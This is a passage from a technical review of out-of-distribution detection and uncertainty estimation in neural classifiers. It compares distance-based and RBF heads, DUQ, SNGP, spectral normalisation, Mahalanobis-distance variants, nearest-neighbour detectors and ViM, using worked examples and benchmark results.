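In a two-dimensional test with ten classes, the distance head with softmax was equally confident throughout unbounded wedges, while the one-vs-rest distance head was confident only around the training data. The one-vs-rest head's centres also ended up near the middle of their classes. The softmax head's centres lay elsewhere, as softmax doesn't require them to be near the middle.

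Padhy and colleagues then measured calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images and on versions corrupted at five levels of severity. Both one-vs-rest heads were about as accurate as the standard softmax head and better calibrated, especially under heavy corruption. The distance-based one was the best calibrated. The distance head with softmax was so underconfident on CIFAR-10 that its calibration improved as corruption made it less accurate.

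On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the linear one-vs-rest head matched softmax in accuracy, but the distance version was less accurate. Padhy and colleagues suspect that even a batch of 4,096 images contains too few examples of each class to learn good centres. On CLINC, a dataset of dialogue-system requests covering 150 intents, the distance version reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.079 to 0.052, but its accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 90.2% for softmax.

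The ranking for OOD detection is quite different. These are the AUROCs:

| Training data, OOD data | Linear, softmax | Distance, softmax | Linear, one-vs-rest | Distance, one-vs-rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 73.3 | 74.8 | 84.5 | 68.1 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 70.3 | 82.6 | 89.3 | 61.9 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 80.0 | 78.6 | 80.2 | 76.7 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 64.2 | 67.4 | 67.0 | 59.7 |

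The best-calibrated head is the worst detector in every row. Padhy and colleagues explain that it gives low confidence both to unfamiliar images and to familiar ones that it misclassifies. This overlap lowers AUROC, but low confidence in both cases helps a user who wants to avoid wrong answers. When they measured accuracy on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images, keeping only predictions above a confidence threshold, both one-vs-rest heads were more accurate than softmax.

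The overlap can explain only part of the poor AUROC. If a network misclassifies one familiar image in ten, ranking all of those images as less familiar than every OOD image lowers AUROC by only 10 points. On CIFAR-10, the distance version's AUROC is 32 and 38 points below 100, which means that many correctly classified images must also have low confidence.

The linear one-vs-rest head's large gain over softmax on CIFAR-10 is measured against a weak softmax baseline. The MSP's AUROC with CIFAR-10 and SVHN is 70.3 here, whereas Liu, Owens and colleagues, who introduced the energy score, measured 91.9. On CIFAR-100, the one-vs-rest output adds only 0.2 and 2.8 points.

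### Radial basis function heads

A *radial basis function* (RBF) depends only on the distance from a centre. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, built a one-vs-rest head from such functions and called the method DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification). Its output for class $k$ is

$$K_k = \exp\left(-\frac{\|W_k h - c_k\|^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right),$$

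where $c_k$ is the class centre, $n$ is its number of entries and $\sigma$ is a constant called the length scale. Each class has its own matrix $W_k$, so it can ignore features that don't matter to it. The predicted class is the one with the largest $K_k$.

For CIFAR-10, the length scale is 0.1. The output is 0.61 when the entries of $W_k h$ typically differ from those of the centre by 0.1, 0.14 when they differ by 0.2, and 0.01 when they differ by 0.3. Far from every centre, all the outputs are practically zero.

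Training uses the one-vs-rest loss with $K_k$ in place of $p_k$. Some convolutional networks used RBF outputs in the 1990s, but researchers abandoned them because the gradients vanished and the centres were unstable. The logarithm in the loss helps with the vanishing gradients. For the correct class, $-\log K_y$ is the squared distance divided by $2n\sigma^2$, so its gradient is still large when an example is so far from the centre that $K_y$ itself is almost flat.

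To keep the centres stable, DUQ replaces gradient descent on them with a moving average. For each class it keeps a running sum $m_k$ of the transformed features and a running count $N_k$ of the examples. After each batch it updates both and divides:

$$m_k \leftarrow \gamma m_k + (1-\gamma)\sum_i W_k h_i, \qquad N_k \leftarrow \gamma N_k + (1-\gamma)\,n_k, \qquad c_k = \frac{m_k}{N_k}.$$

The sum covers the $n_k$ examples of class $k$ in the batch. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a typical batch moves the centre about a thousandth of the way towards the batch's average.

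With 512 features and centres of 512 entries, this head needs 2.6 million weights for ten classes, compared with 5,130 parameters for a linear head. For a thousand classes, this head would need 262 million weights.

On CIFAR-10, DUQ without any further constraint matched the accuracy of softmax (94.2% against 94.1%). Its detection results depended heavily on the data. With a network trained on Fashion-MNIST and handwritten digits as the unfamiliar images, the head alone had an AUROC of 94.8, well above the softmax network's 84.3. With a network trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN as the unfamiliar images, it had an AUROC of 86.1, below the softmax network's 90.6. Confidence that falls to zero with distance is evidently not enough for reliable detection, which also depends on the features.

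A related head still normalises the class probabilities to sum to 1, but becomes uncertain far from the class centres. *A t-distribution based operator for enhancing out of distribution robustness* (Antonello and Garner, 2020) makes each class's score fall as a power of the distance instead of exponentially. In the simplest version, the probabilities are proportional to $1/(1 + d_k^2)$, where $d_k$ is the distance to the centre of class $k$. With centres at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the top probability is 0.83 at (1, 0) and 0.51 at (100, 0), whereas a softmax over negative squared distances gives practically 1 at (100, 0). On small greyscale datasets, this head usually detected unfamiliar images better than the MSP. On CIFAR-10, it was better than the MSP at detecting random noise but worse at detecting LSUN scenes. Equal probabilities are ambiguous, since an input halfway between two classes also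 gets them.

### Feature collapse

*Feature collapse* is the mapping of visibly different inputs to nearly the same feature vector. Van Amersfoort and colleagues give an example with two input numbers, both normally between about −3 and 3, where the correct label depends only on the sign of the first. The best classifier ignores the second number, so its feature extractor can drop it. If it does, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) have the same features, and any head that uses only those features must treat them alike. A distance head would place (1, 1000) as close to the class centre as (1, 0), even though 1000 is far outside the normal range.

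Whether the detector should flag (1, 1000) depends on what the second number means. An extreme value in a medical record probably matters, but van Amersfoort and colleagues suggest that a classifier may safely ignore the temperature on a distant planet. The labels don't distinguish between these cases. A network that preserves every difference between inputs will also be sensitive to irrelevant ones, which can make classification harder.

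Training a distance head may encourage feature collapse because it pulls varied images towards one centre. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect this is why DUQ did poorly on CIFAR-10 without a constraint. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) relates feature collapse to *neural collapse*, in which training draws the features of each class towards a single point.

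The usual goal is a *bi-Lipschitz* extractor, one that keeps feature distances within fixed multiples of input distances:

$$L_1\|x - x'\| \leq \|h(x) - h(x')\| \leq L_2\|x - x'\|.$$

With $L_1 = 0.5$ and $L_2 = 2$, two inputs 10 apart have features between 5 and 20 apart. The lower bound keeps different inputs from collapsing to the same features, and the upper bound keeps tiny input changes from causing large feature changes. For an extractor that turns 3,072 pixel values into 512 features, the lower bound can't hold for all possible inputs, because 512 dimensions are too few to keep them all far enough apart. It could hold at most on a smaller set, such as realistic photographs.

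### DUQ's gradient penalty

DUQ encourages this behaviour with an extra term in the loss:

$$\lambda\left(\Big\|\nabla_x \sum_k K_k\Big\|^2 - 1\right)^2.$$

The penalty depends on the gradient of the summed outputs with respect to the pixels of each training image, and it is zero when the gradient has length 1. A gradient of length 0.1 gives a penalty of about $0.98\lambda$, so training pushes the sum to respond more to the input.

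A one-sided penalty, which applies only to gradients with norm above 1, enforces smoothness but allows the output to be constant. In a two-dimensional test, it left regions of high confidence well outside the training data, as did training without a penalty. The two-sided penalty confined high confidence to the data.

The penalty doesn't guarantee a bi-Lipschitz extractor. It constrains one gradient per image, and the output can stay constant in all 3,071 pixel directions at right angles to that gradient. For this reason, van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation speculative. Penalising the features directly would be more natural, but their computationally practical estimate of that penalty was too noisy for larger datasets. They also tried an invertible extractor, which rules out exact collapse, but couldn't get good accuracy from it on larger images.

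On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised AUROC against SVHN from 86.1 to 92.7, slightly above softmax and close to the 93.3 of a five-network ensemble. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%. On Fashion-MNIST, the penalty added only 0.7 points of AUROC, and stronger penalties made detection of the digits worse. Most of DUQ's advantage there therefore came from the head and its loss.

The penalty made training much slower. On a 1080 Ti graphics card, one pass through the training data took 21 seconds for softmax, 27 for DUQ without the penalty and 103 for DUQ with it, about as long as for five separate softmax networks. When making predictions, DUQ was only 25% slower than a single softmax network.

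DUQ was also difficult to scale up. In *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022), it failed to reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a ResNet-50. The researchers blamed the gradient penalty and replaced it with spectral normalisation. After careful tuning, the whole network trained successfully, but less stably than DDU, which fits Gaussians to the features after training.

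### Spectral normalisation

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduces SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), a method that uses spectral normalisation and relies on *residual connections*. These connections add a layer's input to its output, so a block computes $x + g(x)$. If $g$ multiplies distances by at most $\alpha$, where $\alpha < 1$, then two inputs a distance $D$ apart differ by at most $\alpha D$ after $g$. This is too little to cancel their original difference, so the block's outputs are between $(1-\alpha)D$ and $(1+\alpha)D$ apart.

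To limit $g$, SNGP controls the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. After every training step, it estimates this value and scales the matrix down if the estimate exceeds a limit $c$. For example, if the estimate is 3 and $c$ is 0.95, it multiplies every weight in the matrix by $0.95/3 \approx 0.32$.

This guarantee is weak in a deep network because the bounds multiply across blocks. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and twelve blocks, as in the network that Liu and colleagues used for their two-dimensional tests, two inputs 10 apart could end up between 0.002 and about 1,300 apart. With $\alpha = 0.95$, the lower bound is practically zero.

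The guarantee doesn't apply to the photograph experiments. The theorem requires a limit of at most 1, but convolutional layers lost accuracy at limits that low, so the experiments used 6. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that something other than the theorem may explain the results. For the language model BERT, they normalised only one layer near the output, because they found that pre-training already preserved distances well and that constraining the other layers could do harm.

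### A Gaussian process as the head

SNGP replaces the linear head with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs. The outputs for two feature vectors $h$ and $h'$ have correlation $\exp(-\|h - h'\|^2/2)$, which is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. Far from the training data, the training examples barely constrain the function, so its value becomes uncertain.

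An exact Gaussian process compares every pair of training examples, which would be 2.5 billion pairs for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. SNGP avoids this with *random features*:

$$\Phi(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\cos(Wh + b).$$

The matrix $W$ and the offsets $b$ are random and stay fixed during training. The experiments on photographs used vectors of $D = 1024$ cosines. The dot product of two such vectors approximates the correlation above. For distant inputs it should be zero, but random error shifts it by about 0.03 in either direction.

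The logit is $z_k = \Phi(h)\cdot\beta_k$, where $\beta_k$ are learned weights. Because a cosine never exceeds 1, the length of $\Phi$ never exceeds $\sqrt{2}$, so the logits can't grow without limit as the input moves away from the training data. This removes the unbounded growth that Hein and colleagues' theorem relies on, whether or not the head also estimates a variance.

The variance comes from a matrix that records which directions of $\Phi$ the training data covers:

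$$\Sigma_k^{-1} = I + \sum_i p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})\,\Phi_i\Phi_i^{\top}, \qquad v_k(x) = \Phi(x)^{\top}\Sigma_k\,\Phi(x).$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is the softmax probability of class $k$ for training example $i$. If the examples contribute a total of 99 in one direction, a unit vector in that direction has a variance of 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01, compared with 1 in a direction where they contribute nothing. An example with $p_{ik} = 0.5$ has a weight of 0.25, and one with $p_{ik} = 0.99$ has a weight of about 0.01, so confidently classified examples reduce the variance much less than uncertain ones.

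To make a prediction, SNGP runs the network once, draws ten sets of logits from normal distributions with means $z_k$ and variances $v_k$, applies softmax to each set and averages the results. Large variances scatter the logits and bring the averaged probabilities closer together. A common approximation flattens the probabilities in the same way by dividing each logit by $\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}$. With this approximation, the top probability for logits of 2, 1 and 0 falls from 0.665 without variance to 0.62 for a variance of 1, 0.49 for 10 and 0.39 for 100.

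The variance of 1 far from the data in the example above therefore barely reduces confidence. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues multiplied the identity matrix $I$ by 0.001, which allows variances up to about 1,000 times larger. So SNGP's uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs depends partly on this constant, which the user has to choose.

### Which part of SNGP helps

Liu and colleagues tested spectral normalisation and the Gaussian process separately and together on a wide residual network. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve. This area also rises as detection improves but, unlike AUROC, it depends on the proportion of test images that are unfamiliar. Guessing would score about 0.72 when the unfamiliar images are the full SVHN test set and 0.5 when they come from the other CIFAR dataset.

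| Network | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, SVHN | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.745 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.879 | 0.745 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.876 | 0.746 |
| SNGP (both) | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.923 | 0.801 |
| DUQ | 0.973 | 0.854 | 0.878 | 0.732 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.964 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.780 |

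On CIFAR-100, neither the distance-based head nor spectral normalisation improves detection alone, but using both clearly does. This would be expected if a distance-based head needs features that preserve distance. On CIFAR-10 with SVHN, either the new head alone or spectral normalisation with an ordinary linear head gives nearly the whole gain. On CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, which is the harder test, the new head contributes more than the normalisation.

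The scoring rule complicates this comparison. For every network, Liu and colleagues used the score

$$u = \frac{N}{N + \sum_k e^{z_k}},$$

where $N$ is the number of classes. It falls as the sum of exponentials rises, so it ranks inputs in exactly the same order as the energy score. The formula contains no variance, which can therefore matter only if it has already changed the logits. Liu and colleagues chose the score because it worked better for distance-aware models, which may put the ordinary network at a disadvantage.

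SNGP was about as accurate as the ordinary network, with 95.9% compared with 96.0% on CIFAR-10 and 79.9% compared with 79.8% on CIFAR-100. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.090, compared with 0.153 for the ordinary network and 0.087 for the ensemble. Using only spectral normalization or only the Gaussian process layer made this gap larger than the ordinary network's. A CIFAR-10 prediction took 6.25 milliseconds with SNGP, 3.91 with the ordinary network and 38.10 with the ensemble.

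The method also helped with text. On CLINC, where the unfamiliar inputs are requests outside the 150 intents, BERT's AUROC rose from 89.7 to 92.2 with spectral normalisation, 94.1 with the Gaussian process and 96.9 with both.

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) counts SNGP among the strongest methods that need only one network, but notes that it doesn't capture the disagreement between different networks that fit the same training data.

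### Do the constraints preserve distance?

Better detection doesn't prove that the constraints preserve distance, since they also regularise the network in other ways. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) measured the distances directly for eight methods, including ensembles and dropout. It compared each method's ordinary training with training that added either spectral normalisation or weight decay. The test drew 20,000 random pairs of inputs, kept the closest quarter and computed the rank correlation between input distances and feature distances. A correlation of 1 would mean that both distances rank these pairs in the same order.

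Spectral normalisation raised the correlation for all eight methods, by 0.15 to 0.35 and by 0.21 overall. Weight decay left it practically unchanged, so general regularisation is an unlikely explanation. This is good evidence that spectral normalisation helps preserve distance, even though the theorem guarantees little for deep networks. But a higher average correlation doesn't rule out collapse for particular inputs. The test also measures distance between raw inputs, and two photographs of the same dog, shifted by a few pixels, can differ more in their pixel values than photographs of two different animals.

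Other work looks for constraints that are stricter or need less computation. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) lists gradient penalties, orthogonal weight matrices and reversible networks as alternatives to spectral normalisation, which it describes as the best compromise between stability and computation. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces DUQ's feature extractor with a network that is bi-Lipschitz by construction, so it needs no gradient penalty.

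Researchers sometimes leave the feature extractor of a large pre-trained network unchanged. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) adds a spectrally normalised head to a vision transformer. The normalisation enforces only the upper Lipschitz bound, and only within the head. The method assumes that the transformer's features have not collapsed during pre-training, and the head can't repair them if they have.

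### Stacked RBF layers

*Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) uses several RBF layers instead of one. Each hidden layer computes its input's distances to a set of centres and uses the resulting activations to form a new feature vector. An input far from every centre has activations near zero, so its new feature vector lies near the origin. If a class centre in the next layer is also near the origin, the network would confidently assign the input to that class.

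To prevent this, each layer passes on its largest activation. The next layer multiplies its own activations by 1.1 times that value, with this factor capped at 1. If an input's largest activation in the first layer is 0.3, and it then lands almost on a class centre with an activation of 0.95, its final output is only 0.33 × 0.95 = 0.31. Low confidence in an early layer therefore carries through to the end, though the factor of 1.1 lets it recover slightly.

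The network can also serve as a head on another network's features. The table gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs on the OpenOOD benchmark for methods applied to fixed features from DINOv2, a large pre-trained image network. GEN is a variant of the entropy score for an ordinary head. Relative Mahalanobis distance uses Gaussians fitted to the same features.

| Training data | MSP | GEN | Stacked RBF | Relative Mahalanobis |
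|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.7 / 90.3 | 97.0 / 97.9 | 96.0 / 97.6 | 98.3 / 99.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.9 / 87.3 | 88.4 / 91.7 | 89.2 / 93.2 | 95.2 / 97.5 |
| ImageNet-200 | 79.1 / 86.3 | 88.0 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 96.8 | 94.8 / 98.9 |
| ImageNet-1K | 67.8 / 73.0 | 70.2 / 75.2 | 78.8 / 92.6 | 83.8 / 96.3 |

The RBF head is far better than the MSP, but changing only the ordinary head's score from MSP to GEN gives most of the same improvement on every dataset except ImageNet-1K. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't require training a new head, is better than the RBF head in every row of the table, for both near-OOD and far-OOD images. It is also better in six of eight results with features from CLIP, a network pre-trained on images and captions.

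The MSP baseline may also have a numerical problem. Its false positive rate is exactly 100% in nearly every test, which is odd for a score with an AUROC of 86.7. OpenOOD sets the threshold to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images. If more than 5% of them have a top probability that the computer rounds to exactly 1, the detector can reach 95% only by flagging every image. This would also lower the AUROC, which counts a tie between a familiar and an unfamiliar image as half correct.

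With ResNet features, the stacked RBF head loses its advantage over the MSP. It beats the MSP results that Zhang and colleagues reported for OpenOOD in only three of eight comparisons. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 69.6%, compared with 77.3% for the benchmark's standard networks. Much of the head's success with DINOv2 and CLIP must therefore come from those models' features.

A final experiment varied the number of trainable head layers from one to four, using CIFAR-10 and fixed CLIP features. Detection improved slightly with more RBF layers but got worse with more ordinary ReLU layers. The paper suggests that feature collapse can occur within the head itself, even when its input features are good. However, the ReLU heads used the MSP as their score, so part of the decline could come from deeper heads being more confident overall.

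## Distance and support-vector detectors added beside a softmax head

Relative Mahalanobis distance, which outperformed the stacked RBF head in every DINOv2 comparison, is used as a separate detector beside the trained network's softmax head. The softmax head still assigns the label. The detector is fitted to the feature vectors of the training images and only checks whether an input resembles those images. It can therefore reject an image that the softmax head labels "cat" with 99% confidence.

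Comparisons between such detectors are cleaner than comparisons between heads, because two detectors on the same network work with identical features.

### Mahalanobis distance

A class's features usually vary more in some directions than in others, and Euclidean distance doesn't account for this. Suppose a class has its centre at (0, 0), with a variance of 9 in the first direction and 0.25 in the second. The standard deviations are then 3 and 0.5. Mahalanobis distance measures how many standard deviations a point is from the centre, so it is 1 for (3, 0) and 3 for (0, 1.5), although (3, 0) is twice as far away in Euclidean distance. Detectors usually use the squared distances, 1 and 9, which give the same order.

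*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) turned this distance into a detector for deep networks. The basic version has three steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and average the feature vectors of each class $k$ to get its mean $\mu_k$.
2. Subtract from every feature vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from all these differences together.
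3. For a new input with features $h$, compute the squared distance to every class mean and use the smallest as the OOD score:

$$M(h) = \min_k\, (h-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_k).$$

Multiplying by the inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ divides by the variance in each direction, as in the example, and also accounts for features that rise and fall together.

Sharing one covariance matrix between the classes links the detector to the softmax head. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces this shared covariance to linear discriminant analysis, which models each class as a Gaussian. As in a squared-distance prototype head, the term that depends only on the input, here $h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$, cancels in softmax and leaves a linear head. The detector keeps this term, which makes its score grow in every direction away from the data.

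The survey reports that choosing the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance is about as accurate as softmax, and takes this as support for the Gaussian assumption. The support is limited because accuracy depends only on the boundaries between classes, whereas a detector's performance also depends on how the features are distributed far from their means.

The 2018 version also shifted each pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance to the nearest class, much as ODIN shifts pixels to raise the top probability. It computed a score at each of several layers and combined the scores with a logistic regression, which must be trained on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Most later work uses only the features just before the head, so it does not need those training examples.

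When a distance-based detector runs beside a softmax head, the class nearest to an input may differ from the class the head predicts. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), which looks for anomalies in tissue images, therefore measures the distance to the predicted class. It also sets a separate threshold for each predicted class, so the distance and the threshold refer to the same class.

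### Relative distance and separate covariances

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) proposed a correction for near-OOD inputs in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. They fit one more Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the labels, and subtract the squared distance to it:

$$\text{relative distance} = \min_k M_k(h) - M_0(h).$$

Here $M_k$ is the squared distance to class $k$ and $M_0$ is the squared distance to the overall mean. Suppose two equally common classes have means of (−4, 0) and (4, 0) and a variance of 1 in both directions. The overall mean is (0, 0). The overall variance is 17 in the first direction, because it includes the gap between the classes, but still 1 in the second.

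| Feature vector | Nearest class | Overall | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0), a class mean | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| (4, 5) | 25 | 25.9 | −0.9 |
| (0, 0), between the classes | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The point (4, 5) is the least familiar by the plain distance, but by the relative distance it is exactly as familiar as a class mean. Any deviation in the second direction adds equally to both terms and cancels, so only the direction that separates the classes affects the result. The same cancellation occurs in larger feature spaces. With ten classes, the relative distance depends on at most nine directions, regardless of the number of features. This removes variation that is unrelated to the classes and can obscure a near-OOD input, but an input that is unusual only in the other directions goes undetected.

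The effect of using relative distance therefore varies between networks. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports an average FPR95 of 42.5% for plain distance and 41.8% for relative distance across 44 ImageNet networks. On one ResNet-50, relative distance raised FPR95 from 49.5% to 62.5%. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) reports the largest gains from relative distance on networks that had been pre-trained but not fine-tuned on ImageNet. The frozen DINOv2 features in the stacked RBF comparison came from such a network, which may be why relative distance did so well there.

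DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty), from Mukhoti and colleagues, gives each class its own covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$. It trains the network with spectral normalisation to limit feature collapse, then fits the Gaussians and uses the negative log density as its OOD score:

$$-\log \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of training images in class $k$. The softmax head keeps a role in measuring uncertainty. Its entropy indicates whether an image is ambiguous between known classes, while the density indicates whether the image is unfamiliar. An image halfway between "cat" and "dog" could have high entropy and still lie in a dense region.

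Estimating a separate covariance matrix for each class takes much more data than estimating a shared one. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, but a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features. A covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than features has no inverse without regularisation. Müller and Hein note that attempts to use models with separate matrices as post-hoc detectors on ImageNet have not succeeded so far.

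### Dividing out the length of the features

The plain Mahalanobis detector works very well on some networks and badly on others that classify just as accurately. Müller and Hein compare two transformers on NINCO, a set of images checked by hand to contain no ImageNet classes. The detector wrongly accepted 31.3% of the images with one network and 58.2% with the other, even though the second classified ImageNet more accurately (87.1% against 84.5%).

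They attribute the difference to the length of the feature vectors. In many dimensions, Gaussian vectors all have nearly the same length. For example, with 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, the length is almost always between 30 and 34. The features of the better detector's network behaved roughly like this. In the other network, lengths varied widely both between and within classes.

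Such variation can make short feature vectors look familiar. Suppose a class has its mean at (10, 0) and, because lengths vary so much, a variance of 25 in the first direction and 1 in the second. The point (10, 4) has a squared distance of 0/25 + 16/1 = 16. Halving the vector gives (5, 2), which points the same way but has a squared distance of only 25/25 + 4/1 = 5. Müller and Hein saw this pattern in real features. Detection improved when they lengthened the features of unfamiliar images and got worse when they shortened them.

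*Mahalanobis++* divides every feature vector by its length, both when fitting the means and covariance and when scoring a new input. For example, the points (10, 4) and (5, 2) become identical. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that the method has no settings to tune.

Normalising the features reduced average FPR95 across the 44 ImageNet networks from 42.5% to 34.9% and helped on 41 of them. The network that had accepted 58.2% of the NINCO images now accepted 31.3%. Normalisation also helped on 17 sets of simple synthetic images, including plain black ones, which contain little variation and often produce short feature vectors. A detector failed on a set if it accepted at least 10% of the images. The unnormalised detector failed on 5, 10 or 14 sets, depending on which of three networks it used, while the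 normalised detector failed on none with any of them.

Two of the three networks that did not improve were trained with a recipe that already produces feature vectors of similar length, which supports the explanation. Pearce and colleagues found that short feature vectors can indicate an unfamiliar input, and discarding length loses that information. However, Müller and Hein find that unfamiliar images do not have shorter feature vectors on every network.

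Janiak and colleagues make the amount of normalisation adjustable by dividing each feature vector by a power of its length, $h/\|h\|^\beta$. With $\beta = 0$ the features are unchanged, and with $\beta = 1$ they all have length 1. On 12 ImageNet transformers, average FPR95 was 37.2% for $\beta = 0$, 36.0% for $\beta = 1$ and 35.3% when they chose $\beta$ for each network using only familiar images. They based the choice on how many directions the features vary in locally and how quickly the variance within classes falls from the largest direction to the smallest. Choosing $\beta$ helped mainly by detecting when not to normalise, since most of the 0.7-point gain over $\beta = 1$ came from reversing an increase of about three points that full normalisation had caused on two networks.

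*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) combined normalised features from two layers of a CIFAR-10 network. Adding a training term that pulls features toward their class centres lowered average AUROC from 94.8 to 93.7. The drop is small but fits the concern that compact classes discard useful detail. The method's lead over other detectors is less informative, because its last stage was trained on 5,000 SVHN images and one of its three test sets consisted of other SVHN images.

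The choice of network matters more than any of these refinements. For CIFAR-100, Müller and Hein measured an average FPR95 of 72.9% for normalised Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet-18 and 18.6% on a small transformer pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet. Normalisation lowered the FPR95 by about seven points on each network.

### Nearest neighbours and ViM

A Gaussian's density falls with distance from the mean, but a class's features may not follow this pattern. If a class's training features are spread evenly around a circle of radius 5 centred on the origin, their mean is (0, 0). The Mahalanobis detector gives that point the best possible score, although every training feature is 5 away from it. A *nearest-neighbour* detector avoids this by storing the training features.

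The version that Sun and colleagues proposed in 2022 scales every vector to length 1 and uses the distance from a new input's vector to the $k$-th nearest stored vector as the OOD score. A larger $k$ makes the score less sensitive to odd training examples. For example, if one stray training example lies at distance 0.1 and the next two nearest lie at 0.8 and 0.9, the input scores 0.1 with $k = 1$ and looks familiar, but it scores 0.9 with $k = 3$.

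The nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution, but plain distance weights all directions equally. A small deviation in a direction where familiar features hardly vary therefore has little effect on the distance, even when it is good evidence that the input is unfamiliar. On the 44 ImageNet networks, the detector had an average FPR95 of 48.9%, 14 points worse than normalised Mahalanobis distance. At least on these features, Mahalanobis distance seems to gain more from how it weights directions than it loses by wrongly assuming a Gaussian shape.

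Deep k-nearest neighbours, an earlier method from Papernot and McDaniel, finds an image's nearest neighbours at several layers and checks their labels. For example, it might find ten neighbours at each of three layers for an image that the network calls a cat. If 28 of the 30 are cats, the layers support the prediction, but if only 12 are, something is probably wrong. The method compares the number of disagreeing neighbours with the numbers for held-out familiar images. This can reveal an image that looks like a cat only at the final layer. But since the count ignores how far away the neighbours are, a distant image can still pass if its nearest neighbours share a label.

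ViM (virtual-logit matching) uses the logits as well as the features. It finds the main subspace, spanned by the directions in which the training features vary most. For each input, it measures the length $r$ of the part of the feature vector outside that subspace and adds an extra logit, $\alpha r$. ViM sets the constant $\alpha$ so that the extra logit has the same average over the training images as the largest ordinary logit. The OOD score is the extra logit's softmax probability.

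Suppose the training images have an average largest logit of 10 and an average leftover length of 2, so $\alpha = 5$. An input with logits of 10, 3 and 1 and a leftover length of 1 gets an extra logit of 5 and a score of 0.007. With the same logits but a leftover length of 3, the extra logit is 15 and the score is 0.993. No score computed from the logits alone could distinguish these inputs. ViM ranks inputs in the same order as $\alpha r + E$, where $r$ is the leftover length and $E$ is the energy, so it amounts to the energy score plus a measure of how much of the feature vector lies outside the main subspace.

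ViM had an average FPR95 of 41.9% on the 44 networks, the best among the methods not based on Mahalanobis distance. It was about as good as the unnormalised Mahalanobis detector and seven points worse than the normalised one.

### Storage and computation

The detectors differ greatly in how much they must store. The table shows how many numbers each one keeps for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 (512 features, 50,000 training images) and an ImageNet ResNet-50 (2,048 features, 1.28 million training images). The counts follow from the sizes of the means, matrices and stored vectors.

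| Component | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax head, for comparison | 5,130 | 2.0 million |
| Mahalanobis | 0.14 million | 4.1 million |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.27 million | 6.2 million |
| ViM | at most 0.13 million | at most 2.1 million |
| One Gaussian per class (DDU) | 1.3 million | 2.1 billion |
| Nearest neighbours, all images | 26 million | 2.6 billion |

Stored as 32-bit numbers, the ImageNet features take up about 10 gigabytes, compared with roughly 100 megabytes for the ResNet-50 itself. The network performs about 4 billion multiplications per image. Scoring the image with the Mahalanobis detector adds about 6 million, while an exact search through all the stored features adds 2.6 billion. Keeping only a sample of the training features, or using approximate search, reduces both storage and computation but can miss the true neighbours.

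### One-class support vector machines

A *one-class SVM* draws a boundary around the training features without needing any examples of unfamiliar inputs. It compares a new input with stored training examples through a kernel, usually

$$K(h, h_i) = e^{-\gamma\|h-h_i\|^2},$$

which is 1 when the two vectors coincide and approaches zero as they move apart. The detector accepts the input if

$$\sum_i a_i K(h, h_i) \geq \rho.$$

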